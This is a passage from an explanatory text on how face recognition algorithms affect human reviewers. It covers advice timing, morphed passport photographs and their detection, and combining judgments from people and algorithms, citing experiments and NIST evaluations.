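An algorithm also seems to have more influence when faces are hard to match for reasons other than masks. In *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) had groups of 20 people judge 30 pairs of faces each. Participants first answered alone, then saw an algorithm's suggestion and similarity score, and could change their answer. The "hard" pairs were those that people in an earlier test had been least sure about. The table shows accuracy before and after participants saw the advice.

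| Accuracy of the advice | Normal pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71% → 80% | 58% → 65% |
| 50% | 69% → 66% | 55% → 56% |
| 5% | 64% → 61% | 54% → 38% |

On normal pairs, people mostly resisted the very bad algorithm. On hard pairs, it lowered their accuracy by 16 percentage points, while the good algorithm raised it by only seven. People started with somewhat more right answers to lose (54%) than wrong ones to correct (42%), but the difference is too small to explain the whole imbalance. On hard pairs, they also found the bad algorithms about as useful as the good one. The groups were small and individual scores varied widely, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. No agency would use an algorithm that is wrong 95% of the time, but a good one can fail repeatedly on one type of image, such as blurred stills.

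Most of these experiments used invented labels, but Kokje and colleagues used the real output of an open-source algorithm, Facenet. People were less accurate when its answer was wrong, by 19 percentage points in one experiment and 29 in another. These figures overstate its influence, because the pairs that confused the algorithm were also harder for people. A companion study, *AI‑augmented decision‑making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), recorded people's answers to similar pairs before they saw any advice. They were right on 89% of the pairs that the algorithm judged correctly but only 74% of those it got wrong, a 15-point difference that its advice could not have caused. Experiments that put different labels on the same pair avoid this problem.

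### Answering before seeing the advice

The algorithm's output can still sway reviewers who answer before seeing it. In the 2025 experiment on difficult pairs, everyone answered first, and many changed right answers to wrong ones after seeing the output.

The companion study compared this remedy with showing the algorithm's answer at once. Eighty-six people judged 40 pairs with the algorithm's answer on the screen. For another 40 pairs, they answered first, saw the algorithm's answer only if it disagreed with theirs, and could then change their minds. They did so in 44% of these disagreements. The algorithm was wrong on three of every 40 pairs. The study's published percentages imply the following error rates.

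| When people saw the advice | Final errors when the algorithm was right | Final errors when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 6% | 28% |
| Only after disagreeing | 4% | 38% |

Overall accuracy was about 92% when people saw the algorithm's advice at once and 93% when the advice was delayed, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But people made more errors with delayed advice when the algorithm was wrong. In those cases, delayed advice can only make a reviewer's first answers worse, because a reviewer who makes the same mistake as the algorithm sees no disagreement, while one who answers correctly sees a disagreement that casts doubt on the right answer.

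Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice reduces overreliance but also makes people reject more good advice. People in this experiment agreed less often with the advice they saw, partly because they saw it only when it contradicted the answer they had already reached. The lower agreement therefore does not prove that the delay made them more independent.

In another experiment, 80 people could choose whether to see the algorithm's label for each pair of faces. They asked for it on 27% of pairs and tended to follow it, right or wrong. Overall, they were no more accurate than when the label was always visible. A further 77 people always saw the label but could ask for the similarity score. They did so on 13% of pairs, apparently when they doubted the label, and then rejected more correct labels.

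Stewart and Kukucka recommend that reviewers record a decision before seeing the scores and document any later change. A court could then see that a reviewer had found no match until they saw the score of 98, a benefit that accuracy figures do not measure.

Agencies can also tell reviewers when the software changes. In the 2025 experiment, one version of the algorithm started at 95% accuracy and fell to 5%. On normal pairs, advice lowered accuracy by four percentage points among people who did not know about the change, and by one point among those who received a notice. With 20 people in each group, this result only weakly suggests that notices help.

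### Hiding scores and shuffling candidates

Some fingerprint examiners have proposed removing the scores and shuffling the candidates. Stewart and Kukucka suggest the same for faces but did not test either measure. White and colleagues shuffled the candidates and hid the scores in their passport study, and the task was still very difficult. The study had no ranked version for comparison, so it does not show whether shuffling helped.

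Hiding valid advice also lowers accuracy. In the companion study by Kokje and colleagues, people's first answers were right about 88% of the time, compared with about 92% when they saw the algorithm's answer at once. Hiding it would therefore have reduced accuracy by about four percentage points, and by seven to nine points with the 95% accurate algorithm in the 2025 experiment.

Hiding only the score, while still showing the label, reduces accuracy less. In the third experiment of Kokje and colleagues' study of design factors, adding a score to the label raised the accuracy of 75 people by 1.1 percentage points. The gain came entirely from pairs the algorithm got right. Most of its wrong answers had scores close to the threshold, but people did not use this as a warning. However, Mueller and colleagues found that showing a label without a score made people overconfident on difficult pairs.

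The score may be more useful for a candidate list than for a single pair, because it can indicate whether the list includes the right person at all. A candidate who scores far above everyone else is probably a better lead than the top candidate of 50 with nearly equal scores. An agency could use the scores without showing them to the reviewer by having the software drop every candidate below a threshold.

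Shuffling makes the search take longer, especially on long lists. In a ranked list, reviewers soon reach a target in the top 25. In a shuffled list of 243, like those in the Williams search, the same target would on average be in position 122. Reviewers who tire or stop early would miss some targets that they would have seen in a ranked list. Shuffling is more practical for a list of eight or ten.

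Stewart and Kukucka also borrow two ideas from police lineups. One is to show candidates one at a time, so that reviewers do not simply pick the best likeness. But in the Italian study by Naser and colleagues, single faces led to more false alarms than a grid did. The other idea is to add similar-looking people who could not have committed the crime, for example because they had already died. If a reviewer chooses one of them, the agency knows at once the choice is wrong.

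Biographies are the easiest information to remove, because a criminal record does not help a reviewer compare two faces. A prison record that rules out a candidate can prevent a wrongful arrest, but an investigator can check it after the reviewer has made a decision from the photographs alone.

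## Morphed photographs in identity documents

Unlike the photographs in the identity checks described so far, a morph blends two people's faces into one image, so either of them may pass as the person pictured. If a passport office accepts a morph, two people can share one passport.

*Face morphing attacks* (Kramer, Mireku and colleagues, 2019) describes how the fraud works. Someone with a clean record applies for a passport using a morph of their own face and a second person's. An official compares it with earlier photographs of the applicant and finds the likeness good enough. The applicant then gives the passport to the second person, who may have a criminal record that prevents travel. The passport is genuine, so inspecting the document will not expose the fraud.

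Nobody knows how common morphed photographs are in identity documents. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), guidance written for NIST, reports that traditional border and immigration checks revealed the known cases, including some in Slovenia. Those checks may well have missed others.

### Why a morph can pass both checks

People who know both contributors will often recognize the blend, but a border officer usually knows neither and sees only a photograph that resembles the traveler. Officers also expect a passport photograph to differ somewhat from its owner, so an imperfect likeness may not make them suspicious.

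Software accepts morphs for a similar reason. A morph's similarity score with each contributor tends to fall between the typical score for two photographs of the same person and the typical score for photographs of two strangers. Suppose that on one system, photographs of the same person usually score above 60, strangers score below 30, and a morph scores about 50 with each contributor. A threshold of 40 lets both contributors through, while a threshold of 55 stops them but also stops genuine travelers whose old or poor photographs score below 55. An agency that lowers its threshold to let those travelers through becomes more vulnerable to morphs.

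The false match rate does not show how vulnerable a system is to morphs, because testers usually measure it on ordinary photographs of different people. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, a continuing public evaluation, therefore separately reports the share of morphs that match both contributors. It uses a threshold that falsely matches one in 10,000 ordinary comparisons of different people.

At a 2026 workshop, NIST's Mei Ngan showed that algorithms from five leading developers miss far fewer true matches than they did seven years ago but are hardly any less vulnerable to morphs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. An algorithm that can match faces despite aging and poor lighting may also accept a blended face. NIST hopes that software able to tell twins apart would also reject morphs.

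### Warnings, training and better morphs

Early experiments suggested that a simple warning would greatly help people reject morphs. Robertson, Kramer and Burton (2017), in *Fraudulent ID using face morphs*, asked 28 students to compare a face with a passport photograph, without mentioning morphs. The students accepted 68% of morphs that contained equal parts of the person shown and someone else. They accepted 91% of genuine photographs and 8% of photographs of a different person. The researchers told another 42 students about morphs, showed them examples and let them answer "match", "mismatch" or "morph". These students accepted only 21% of the equal blends as matches.

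The warned students each saw seven equal blends. Some spotted all seven, while others spotted only one. Students who were better at rejecting different-person pairs also tended to spot more morphs (r = 0.36), but those who were better at accepting true matches did not.

The warning worked partly because these morphs had visible flaws, such as the ghostly outline of a second face. Kramer and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which Robertson's team trained people on similar images. Sensitivity (d′) rose from 0.56 to 2.69 among people who received tips and practiced with feedback, and from 0.96 to 2.32 among those who received only tips.

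When Kramer and colleagues repeated the training with 80 people and higher-quality morphs, this time neither group improved. During practice, people had to pick the morph from two photographs. They were right 51% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 89% in the 2018 study.

The same researchers then tested morphs in person. Forty-seven students, each holding a passport-sized picture, approached 1,410 people on a university campus and asked whether the picture showed the student holding it. After answering, people read tips on spotting morphs and said whether they thought the picture was one.

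| Picture | Accepted as a photograph of the student | Called a morph after the tips |
|---|---|---|
| The student | 83% | 36% |
| Morph of the student and a lookalike | 49% | 64% |
| The lookalike | 16% | 44% |

Before reading the tips, only 15 of the 470 people shown a morph mentioned computer manipulation or anything similar. After reading them, most recognized the morphs, but more than a third also rejected the student's own photograph as a morph. A passport office with that error rate would challenge many honest applicants.

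People who had not been warned accepted fewer of these morphs than of Robertson's cruder ones (49% against 68%). The two tasks differed, but the result suggests that the better morphs were harder to detect even though they did not look more like the people presenting them. Most also resembled one contributor more than the other. Of the 19 morphs that both contributors presented, only one was accepted equally often for both, so the 49% average does not mean that half of these morphs would be accepted for both people.

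In *Can We Detect Face Morphing to Prevent Identity Theft?*, Nightingale, Agarwal and Farid (2020) used blended photographs in both same-person and different-person pairs, so that participants could not rely on visible signs of blending. The same-person blends combined two photographs of one individual. A hundred people compared each blend with an original photograph. Their sensitivity was 0.68, and they were biased toward answering "same". Directing attention to the eyes, nose and mouth and giving feedback reduced the bias but did not improve sensitivity, which was 0.58.

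In a second task, where people judged single photographs, tips and feedback raised sensitivity from 0.21 to 0.53. For an unbiased viewer, that would be an improvement from about 54% correct to 60%. *Perceptual and computational detection of face morphing* (2021), a fuller account by the same researchers, reports that modern face recognition software also struggled to distinguish people from their morphs.

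### Border staff, examiners and super-recognizers

Most of these participants were students or members of the public. Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*, tested 469 people, mostly government employees, from more than 40 countries. They included border guards, passport and visa officers, document examiners and face comparison specialists. Each judged 400 pairs of photographs, in which one was trustworthy and the other might be a morph. The staff averaged 64% accuracy, compared with 57% for 103 students. The 44 face comparison specialists did best, averaging 73%, but their scores ranged from 24% to 99.5%. Length of training in face comparison made no reliable difference.

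These scores are a poor measure of skill because 384 of the 400 pairs contained a morph, so answering "morph" every time would have scored 96%. Staff missed between 35% and 39% of the morphs, depending on the type of image, although the study's conclusion gives a figure close to 30%. They also wrongly flagged 37% of the genuine photographs. Together, these rates imply a sensitivity of about 0.6 to 0.7, no better than the 0.73 that Kramer's passers-by achieved with different morphs after reading the tips.

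The staff's average score rose from 58% on the first hundred pairs to 69% on the last hundred. Godage and colleagues take this as a sign that training would work, but participants could see their scores during the test and may simply have learned that nearly every pair contained a morph. A test with many more genuine photographs would show whether they had become better at telling these from morphs.

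A passport officer who receives a first application may have no trusted photograph for comparison. When 410 of the staff judged photographs without a comparison image, they caught 62% of digital morphs but also flagged 45% of genuine digital photographs. With images that the researchers had printed and scanned, they caught 68% of morphs and flagged 60% of genuine photographs. Their sensitivity (d′) for these printed and scanned images was only about 0.2, which means they could barely tell morphs from genuine photographs.

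Davis, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *The super‐recogniser advantage extends to the detection of digitally manipulated faces*, found that super-recognizers outperformed ordinary viewers on two tests of altered passport photographs, though it is unclear by how much on morphs alone. A poster on the same research, *Does the 'super recogniser' advantage extend to the detection of digitally manipulated faces?* (Busch, Davis and colleagues, 2024), describes the design. Eighty-nine super-recognizers and 92 other people had 15 seconds to compare each suspect photograph with a trusted one. In one test, half of the 60 suspect photographs were altered, and in the other a quarter were. Only about half of the altered photographs were morphs; the rest were retouched portraits or face swaps.

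Christoph Busch, who leads the Norwegian Biometrics Laboratory, told Norwegian SciTech News (2025) that the super-recognizers were better at detecting morphs and at recognizing authentic photographs. His colleague Frøy Løvåsdal, of Norway's National Police Directorate, said the best morphs are almost impossible for people or current algorithms to detect. Løvåsdal sees super-recognizers mainly as mentors whose methods could improve training for other staff. Nobody has yet shown that super-recognizers can pass on this skill, and Kramer's experiments with feedback and tips are a reason to doubt that they can.

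### How well software detects morphs

Detection software works in one of two ways. A single-image detector examines only the suspect photograph and looks for traces of blending. A differential detector compares the suspect photograph with a trusted one, such as one a border gate has just taken of the traveler.

Ngan and Grother report that single-image detectors can work well on kinds of morph they were trained on but often do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds. Differential detectors perform more consistently, because most of them build on face recognition and look for differences in identity instead of traces of a particular blending method. NIST tests both types on photographs that developers have never seen, and adds new kinds of morph as they appear.

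At the 2026 workshop, Ngan gave the example of a leading differential detector that catches about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs. The staff in Godage's study did far worse, catching less than two thirds of morphs and wrongly flagging 37% of genuine photographs, though the images were different.

Some detectors are no better than a person. On the paired photographs in Godage's study, one differential algorithm detected every morph and wrongly flagged only 4% to 6% of genuine photographs, but another classified every photograph as a morph. One single-image algorithm missed no more than 7% of morphs but wrongly flagged more than three quarters of the genuine photographs.

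Even a 1% false alarm rate creates a lot of work if morphs are rare. Suppose 100 of every million travelers carry a morph. The leading detector would catch 72 of them and flag about 10,000 honest travelers, so roughly one alert in 140 would be correct. If staff then judged the flagged photographs by eye, with the error rates from Godage's study, they would confirm about 45 of the morphs and mistake about 3,700 honest travelers' photographs for morphs. Ngan suggests first running detectors in the background and investigating flagged cases afterwards.

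### What to do with a morph alert

A reviewer who receives an alert therefore needs evidence beyond the photograph itself. Ngan and Grother set out different steps for passport offices and borders.

A passport office reviewer first inspects the photograph for visible flaws and, if the applicant submitted it digitally, checks the metadata for when, where and with what software it was made. For a renewal, the reviewer should retrieve all earlier photographs of the person the applicant claims to be and compare them with the new one, using a differential morph detector and face recognition software if the office has them. The reviewer can also search the whole gallery for matches to the new photograph. A genuine photograph should return the applicant's old pictures with very high scores, whereas a morph may return two different people, both with somewhat lower scores. If the reviewer still suspects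 a morph, the office should reject the application, keep the documents as evidence and ask for a trustworthy photograph, preferably one taken by staff in person.

At a border, the officer should send the traveler to a second inspection. Staff there compare the passport photograph with the traveler's face, looking especially for scars, moles and ear details that appear in only one of the two. They also take a new, high-quality photograph and run the detector again. Face recognition software can then compare the passport photograph with both the gate's picture and the new one. If a recent passport's photograph scores unusually low against the new picture, it may be a morph, although aging, injury and surgery can also lower the score.

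If the passport also stores fingerprints or iris images, staff can check those instead of relying on the face. Officials often collect them in person, so an applicant has much less opportunity to manipulate them.

Each agency also has to decide how readily its detector should raise an alert. Ngan and Grother suggest that a passport office facing little fraud could set the detector's threshold high enough that its staff can investigate every alert. The office would then miss more morphs.

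The choice is harder at border gates, because the detector's false alarms add to the number of travelers whom the face matcher already rejects. Ngan and Grother suggest that an agency might make the matcher slightly more tolerant to compensate, but acknowledge that this could let in more impostors. It would also make the gate more likely to accept morphs that the detector misses, and the leading detector misses more than one in four. They also suggest skipping morph detection for passports from countries that take applicants' photographs under supervision, which would reduce false alarms without loosening the matcher.

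### Taking the photograph under supervision

Morphs get into passports because many countries let applicants supply their own photographs. Norwegian SciTech News reports that this is common in Europe, though not in Norway. If an official takes the picture at the passport office and sends it directly into the system, the applicant cannot substitute a blended one. This works even if morphs become too good to detect.

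Supervised capture can require applicants to travel a long way. To shorten the trip, Ngan and Grother suggest authorizing trained and vetted photographers at places such as town halls and post offices to take pictures and send them securely to the passport agency. Photo booths and secure phone apps are less trustworthy because an applicant could hold up a screen showing a morph, so they need software that can detect this.

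A country that adopts supervised capture still has to deal with the passports it issued earlier. Its border officers will also still see passports from countries that accept applicants' own photographs. Supervised capture also does not prevent someone from traveling on a lookalike's genuine passport, since that photograph was never altered.

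## Combining independent judgments from people and algorithms

Taking photographs under supervision does not stop people from using a lookalike's passport, so agencies still need accurate comparisons of ordinary faces. Besides selecting or training better reviewers, an agency can ask several people to judge the same faces separately and then combine their answers. Researchers call this fusion, and it can also include an algorithm's results.

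### Why averaging removes some errors

Suppose three reviewers rate four pairs of faces from −3 (certainly different people) to +3 (certainly the same person), and a positive rating counts as "same". The ratings below are invented.

| Pair | Right answer | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same | +2 | +3 | −1 | +1.3 |
| 2 | Same | −1 | +2 | +2 | +1.0 |
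| 3 | Different | −2 | +1 | −3 | −1.3 |
| 4 | Different | +2 | +1 | +2 | +1.7 |

Each reviewer misjudges two pairs, but their average is wrong only on pair 4. On each of the first three pairs, one reviewer makes a mistake and the other two outweigh it. Pair 4 shows two people who look alike, and all three reviewers mistake them for the same person. Adding ten more reviewers who were misled by the same resemblance would not correct the error.

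A standard formula shows how much shared errors matter. If *n* equally accurate reviewers have errors with variance *v*, and the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of *r*, then:

variance of the average's error = v × [r + (1 − r) / n]

Averaging the judgments of eight reviewers reduces the error variance to an eighth of a single reviewer's if their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0). If the correlation between reviewers' errors is 0.3, averaging four reviewers reduces the variance to 48% and averaging eight reduces it to 39%, but no number of reviewers can reduce it below 30%.

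Agreement between two people is weaker evidence than it seems. *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (White, 2018) describes the case of Steve Talley, whom police arrested after a series of US bank robberies in 2014. His estranged ex-wife identified him in security footage and an FBI facial examiner later supported her identification, but he was not the robber.

### How many reviewers to combine

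White, Burton and colleagues (2013), in *Crowd effects in unfamiliar face matching*, drew random groups from the 300 people who had taken the full Glasgow test and used each group's majority vote as its answer. Groups of four were more accurate than individuals, and groups of 64 averaged 99.5%, which only two of the 300 people beat. Pairs did worse than individuals, apparently because the researchers had to count a split vote as "same".

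The groups improved even without a highly accurate member. Groups of eight or more drawn from the 47 lowest scorers averaged 85%, while the best of those 47 scored 82% alone.

Ratings avoid most ties and give an unsure reviewer less influence. In another experiment, 60 people rated the 40 pairs of the short Glasgow test on a seven-point scale. Half rated how similar the two photographs were, and the other half rated how likely the photographs were to show the same person. The table gives the average AUC.

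| People combined | "How similar?" | "How likely to be the same person?" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 29 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Most of the gain came from the first eight people. With similarity ratings, accuracy levelled off well below 1.0 because nearly everyone found some photographs of different people more alike than some photographs of the same person. Asking whether the photographs showed the same person removed much of this shared error, probably because it led people to discount differences in lighting or expression. An agency that plans to combine ratings should therefore ask reviewers about identity rather than similarity.

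These figures may be somewhat optimistic for a real workplace. The researchers excluded five people who did no better than chance, and an agency that has never tested its staff may employ such people. All the groups in each column also came from the same 30 people, so the small differences between large groups may not recur with other people.

Agencies can combine yes-or-no answers by simple majority vote. In *Face matching as a majority*, Kramer and Javorková (2025) compared several ways of combining answers on three face-matching tests. The majority's choice worked best, and weighting people's opinions brought no benefit. An odd number of reviewers prevents ties.

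Combining several decisions by the same person also improves face matching, according to *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, so an agency with only one available reviewer can still benefit. This can remove errors that vary from one look to the next, but not errors caused by a resemblance that fools the reviewer every time.

Cavazos, Jeckeln and O'Toole (2023), in *Collaboration to improve cross-race face identification*, found that combining judgments substantially improved accuracy for both own-race and other-race faces.

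### Discussing a pair or averaging separate answers

Two reviewers could instead discuss the faces and agree on one answer. Fontenot (2018), in *Study looks at collaboration, facial recognition*, describes an experiment in which Géraldine Jeckeln and colleagues at the University of Texas at Dallas compared discussion with averaging separate answers. Students judged half of a set of face pairs alone and the other half with a partner, using a five-point scale. Individuals had an average AUC of about 0.86, and partners who talked reached about 0.91. Averaging the partners' separate answers gave almost the same result as discussion. In larger groups whose members never met, accuracy peaked at close to perfect with eight people.

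Confident but inaccurate people did not dominate the discussions. Jeckeln said the more influential partner was usually the one who had done better on the test. This may not hold in an office where a junior reviewer has to contradict a supervisor, since none of the students outranked their partners.

Reviewers who answer separately can work in different cities, and the agency keeps a record of who disagreed. When reviewers discuss a match, weaker matchers can improve by working with stronger ones, as Dowsett and Burton found. An agency could get the benefits of both approaches by recording each reviewer's rating before the two of them talk.

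Reviewers who work in different ways should make fewer of the same mistakes. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* gives an example from an experiment on numerical estimates, not faces. People who reasoned analytically missed the right answer by 31.6 on average, and combining 30 of their estimates reduced the average error only to 27.2. Combining one analytical estimate with one intuitive estimate reduced it to 24.8, although the intuitive estimates were less accurate on their own.

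Facial examiners and super-recognizers might complement each other in a similar way, since examiners work feature by feature and super-recognizers seem to judge faces as a whole. But their ratings are not directly comparable. Hahn and colleagues found that examiners use the whole scale, while super-recognizers tend to give highly confident ratings. If a super-recognizer gives +3 and an examiner gives −2, the average is +0.5, or "same", mainly because the super-recognizer uses stronger ratings. An agency would need to put both groups' ratings on a common scale before averaging them.

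### Teams for candidate lists

Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018), in *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, tested averaging judgments on lists like those that passport staff review. They gave 114 students 80 lists of four faces, which the passport office's software had selected as similar to an applicant. Half the lists included the applicant's previous photograph, taken on average 9.6 years earlier. The students rated each face separately on a five-point scale from "certain nonmatch" to "certain match", and repeated the task a week later with new faces.

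Selecting better students improved accuracy modestly. Those who had scored at least one standard deviation above average on the first week's tests got 77.9% of the second week's lists right, compared with 70.5% for everyone. Most of this improvement came from a lower false alarm rate, which was 13.1% for the selected students and 20.8% for everyone.

Averaging judgments helped more than selecting students. The averaged judgments of three students chosen at random reached an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.873 for one student. Three of the selected students reached 0.963, so an agency can benefit from doing both. Teams of more than eight brought no further improvement.

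Some teams of three consistently did better than their members' individual scores predicted. This is more likely because a member too ready to accept a match offset one too reluctant than because the members looked at faces in different ways. The pattern disappeared when Balsdon and colleagues measured accuracy with d′, which removes each person's leaning toward one answer. An agency could therefore consider reviewers' leanings as well as their accuracy when it forms teams.

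Having three people review each list also takes three times as much labor. White and colleagues suggested in 2013 that agencies could send only their difficult comparisons to a group.

### Adding an algorithm as another judge

*Fusing Face-Verification Algorithms and Humans* (O'Toole, Abdi and colleagues, 2007) describes an early attempt to combine human judgments with those of face recognition software. Seven algorithms scored the similarity of faces in pairs of photographs with different lighting. The researchers used partial least squares regression to decide how much weight to give each algorithm, then checked the weights on data they had held back.

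*Face Recognition by Humans and Machines* (O'Toole, 2011) reports that the best of seven algorithms was wrong 12% of the time, and all seven combined were wrong 6% of the time. Adding people's ratings as an eighth source lowered the error rate to 0.3%, even though three of the algorithms were more accurate than people on these pairs of faces.

In *Fusing Individual Algorithms and Humans Improves Face Recognition Accuracy*, O'Toole, Jiang and colleagues (2006) combined the judgments of single people with those of single algorithms. These combinations made 47% fewer errors on average than the algorithms alone. The best weighting of person and algorithm varied widely between combinations.

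In their 2018 test of 20 difficult face pairs, Phillips and colleagues converted each algorithm's scores to the seven-point scale that people had used and averaged them with one person's ratings. The typical examiner working alone had an AUC of 0.93.

| Algorithm | AUC alone | Combined with one examiner |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.68 | No better than one examiner |
| 2016 | 0.76 | About as accurate as two examiners |
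| First 2017 version | 0.85 | About as accurate as two examiners |
| Second 2017 version | 0.96 | Median of 1.0, better than two examiners |

An examiner and the best algorithm also made fewer highly confident errors together than two examiners did. Phillips and colleagues infer that people and machines have different strengths and weaknesses. Adding a third judgment, from the first 2017 algorithm, brought no further improvement.

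Groups of people also did very well on this test, but only if their members were individually accurate. Four examiners or three super-recognizers reached a median of 1.0, whereas ten students reached 0.88, less than a typical examiner alone. Untrained people presumably made too many of the same errors on these pairs for averaging to raise their score to an examiner's level.

The test was too short to show how close to perfect the best combination is. A median of 1.0 means that at least half of the combinations rated all 12 same-person pairs above all eight different-person pairs, which might not happen on a longer test. Three of the researchers were co-inventors on a patent application covering the two 2017 algorithms.

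### How accurate a partner has to be

The 2015 algorithm added nothing to an examiner's judgment, so a partner can evidently be too inaccurate to help. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) investigated how similar in accuracy two partners must be for their combined judgment to help. They reanalyzed the answers of 73 people, including 27 examiners, who had seen 84 upright pairs for 30 seconds each in the 2015 study of examiners. They then did the same for the 184 people who had taken the 2018 test. The machine's scores came from a 2015 algorithm for the first test and from the second 2017 algorithm for the other.

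The researchers first converted the machine's score for each pair, *s*, to the range of the human ratings:

rescaled score = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min) × (h_max − h_min) + h_min

Here s_min and s_max are the machine's lowest and highest scores on the whole test, and h_min and h_max are the lowest and highest human ratings. In the first test, *s* was the distance between two templates, so a higher score meant less similar faces. The human ratings ran in the same direction, from 1 (sure it is the same person) to 5 (sure they are different people).

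Suppose the distances in a test range from 20 to 60 and one pair has a distance of 30. Its rescaled score is (10 / 40) × 4 + 1 = 2, which leans toward "same". If the reviewer rates the pair 4, the average is 3, the middle of the scale.

For each combination, the researchers compared two numbers:

accuracy gap = difference between the two partners' AUCs  
benefit = AUC of the averaged ratings − AUC of the better partner

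Combining two judges helped more when the gap in their accuracy was smaller. The correlation between the benefit and the gap was −0.90 for the 73 combinations of a person with the machine, and −0.74 for all 2,628 pairs of people. On the second test, the correlations were −0.85 and −0.70. Phillips and colleagues call this the proximal accuracy rule, which is to combine two judges only if their accuracy is similar, and otherwise to use the better one. Earlier research had found the same pattern in doctors' diagnoses of breast and skin cancer.

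A person who is less accurate than the machine can still improve the combined result. On the first test, the machine had an AUC of 0.947, and people helped if theirs was no more than 0.092 lower, or at least 0.855. Most people below that level made the result worse than the machine's alone. The researchers therefore compared two methods. One combined everyone's judgments with the machine's, while the other did so only for people within this cut-off and used the machine's answer alone for the rest.

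| Measure | First test, 84 pairs | Second test, 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the machine alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Average AUC, everyone combined with the machine | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Average AUC, only people within the cut-off combined | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| Largest gap at which a person still helped | 0.092 | 0.188 |
| Lowest AUC at which a person still helped | 0.855 | 0.770 |

Combining every reviewer's judgment with the machine's was risky for individual decisions. On the first test, 18 of the 73 combinations (24.7%) were less accurate than the machine alone, and the worst had an AUC of 0.874. On the second test, even the average combination scored below the machine. The weakest reviewers pulled that average down, since the median combination still beat the machine.

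The researchers used a mathematical method to find the best way of dividing everyone into pairs. Without a machine, these pairs were about as accurate as the selective combination of people and machine on the first test, but less accurate on the second. Pairs formed at random did much worse on both tests.

### How far to trust the accuracy rule

The selective method would probably perform worse in use than reported, because Phillips and colleagues measured its accuracy on the same people and photographs they used to choose its cut-offs. They tried a range of cut-offs and kept the one that gave the highest average on each test. A fairer trial would set the cut-off with one group and apply it to new people and new photographs. One of the two cut-offs is also twice the other, so an agency could not simply adopt either.

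Signal detection theory offers one explanation for the difference. If the ratings and rescaled scores vary by the same amount and their errors are unrelated, the sensitivity of the average is:

d′ of the average = (d′ of the better partner + d′ of the weaker partner) / √2

When the partners' errors are independent, the average beats the better partner only if the weaker partner's d′ is at least √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the better partner's. That threshold is equivalent to an AUC of about 0.75 on the first test and 0.76 on the second. The actual thresholds were 0.855 and 0.770, so people and the machine seem to have shared more errors on the first test and made nearly unrelated errors on the second. An agency would have to measure this overlap on its own photographs to know which reviewers help.

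The correlation of −0.90 is also weaker support for the rule than it seems. Everyone in that analysis had the same machine as a partner, and most people were less accurate than the machine, so a smaller gap in accuracy usually meant a better reviewer. The correlation among pairs of people is better evidence that similar accuracy itself matters, because the better partner's accuracy varied from pair to pair.

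Algorithms have improved greatly since 2015 and 2017. Suppose a current one has an AUC of 0.999 on an agency's photographs. By the same calculation, a reviewer would need an AUC of about 0.90 to help if the reviewer's errors were unrelated to the algorithm's, and about 0.98 if the errors overlapped as much as the first test suggests. Few people would reach 0.98 on difficult pairs, and even those who did could add very little.

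To apply the rule, the agency also needs to know how accurate each reviewer is. A short test cannot measure this precisely enough, because one bad mistake on the 20-pair test could lower a reviewer's score by 0.125, about two thirds of that test's cut-off of 0.188. Accuracy also depends on the photographs. The 2015 algorithm that scored 0.947 on the first test appears to be the one that scored only 0.68 on the 20 pairs, since both studies cite the same publication for it. An agency would therefore have to test its staff and software on many images like those they handle at work.

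### Fusion and ordinary review

In fusion, the reviewer rates the faces without seeing the algorithm's output, and a formula combines the rating with that output. In ordinary review, the reviewer sees a label or a ranked list first and then makes the final decision. If the reviewer follows a wrong label, the reviewer and the algorithm make the same error, and averaging cannot remove it. Even when the label is right, the reviewer's rating already reflects part of the algorithm's output, so averaging would count that part twice.

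Reviewers who have the final say do not weigh the machine's answer consistently. According to the 2025 study, people sometimes override correct answers even when they know the machine is generally more accurate than they are.

The experiments that combined people with algorithms used single pairs of faces, whereas police searches return candidate lists. To test the method on a list, an agency could hide the algorithm's scores, shuffle the faces and have a reviewer rate each one before a computer combines the ratings with the scores. The agency would need to set the lowest and highest scores in the conversion formula beforehand, using a large set of earlier comparisons. If it took them from each list instead, the top candidate would always receive the strongest possible "same person" score, even when the person in the probe image was not in the gallery.

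The agency would also have to decide how high an average rating must be to count as a match. In ordinary review, each reviewer applies a personal standard that nobody else can see. White and colleagues noted in 2013 that an organization that collects ratings can set one standard for everyone, lowering it where a missed match would do serious harm and raising it where a false alarm would.

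## Whether review adds accuracy when the algorithm is better

On good photographs, the best face recognition algorithms now make far fewer mistakes than almost any reviewer. A reviewer with the final say can correct an algorithm's rare errors but can also overrule its right answers. Review makes the results more accurate only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes.

### Current accuracy on good and poor photographs

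NIST tests the algorithms that developers submit and publishes regular updates. Using pairs of photographs, it fixes the false match rate, which is the share of different-person pairs that an algorithm wrongly matches, and measures the false non-match rate, which is the share of same-person pairs that it misses. In the software company Neurotechnology's summary of the results for police mugshots, the best algorithm misses 0.20% of same-person pairs and the median developer's algorithm misses 0.44%, at a false match rate of one in 100,000. The test leaves out pairs of a man and a woman, which would be too easy to tell apart.

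Less prominent products are also accurate. The one-to-one test has included more than 350 algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. The algorithm ranked 112th on photographs taken at border crossings missed 1.08% of true matches at a false match rate of one in a million.

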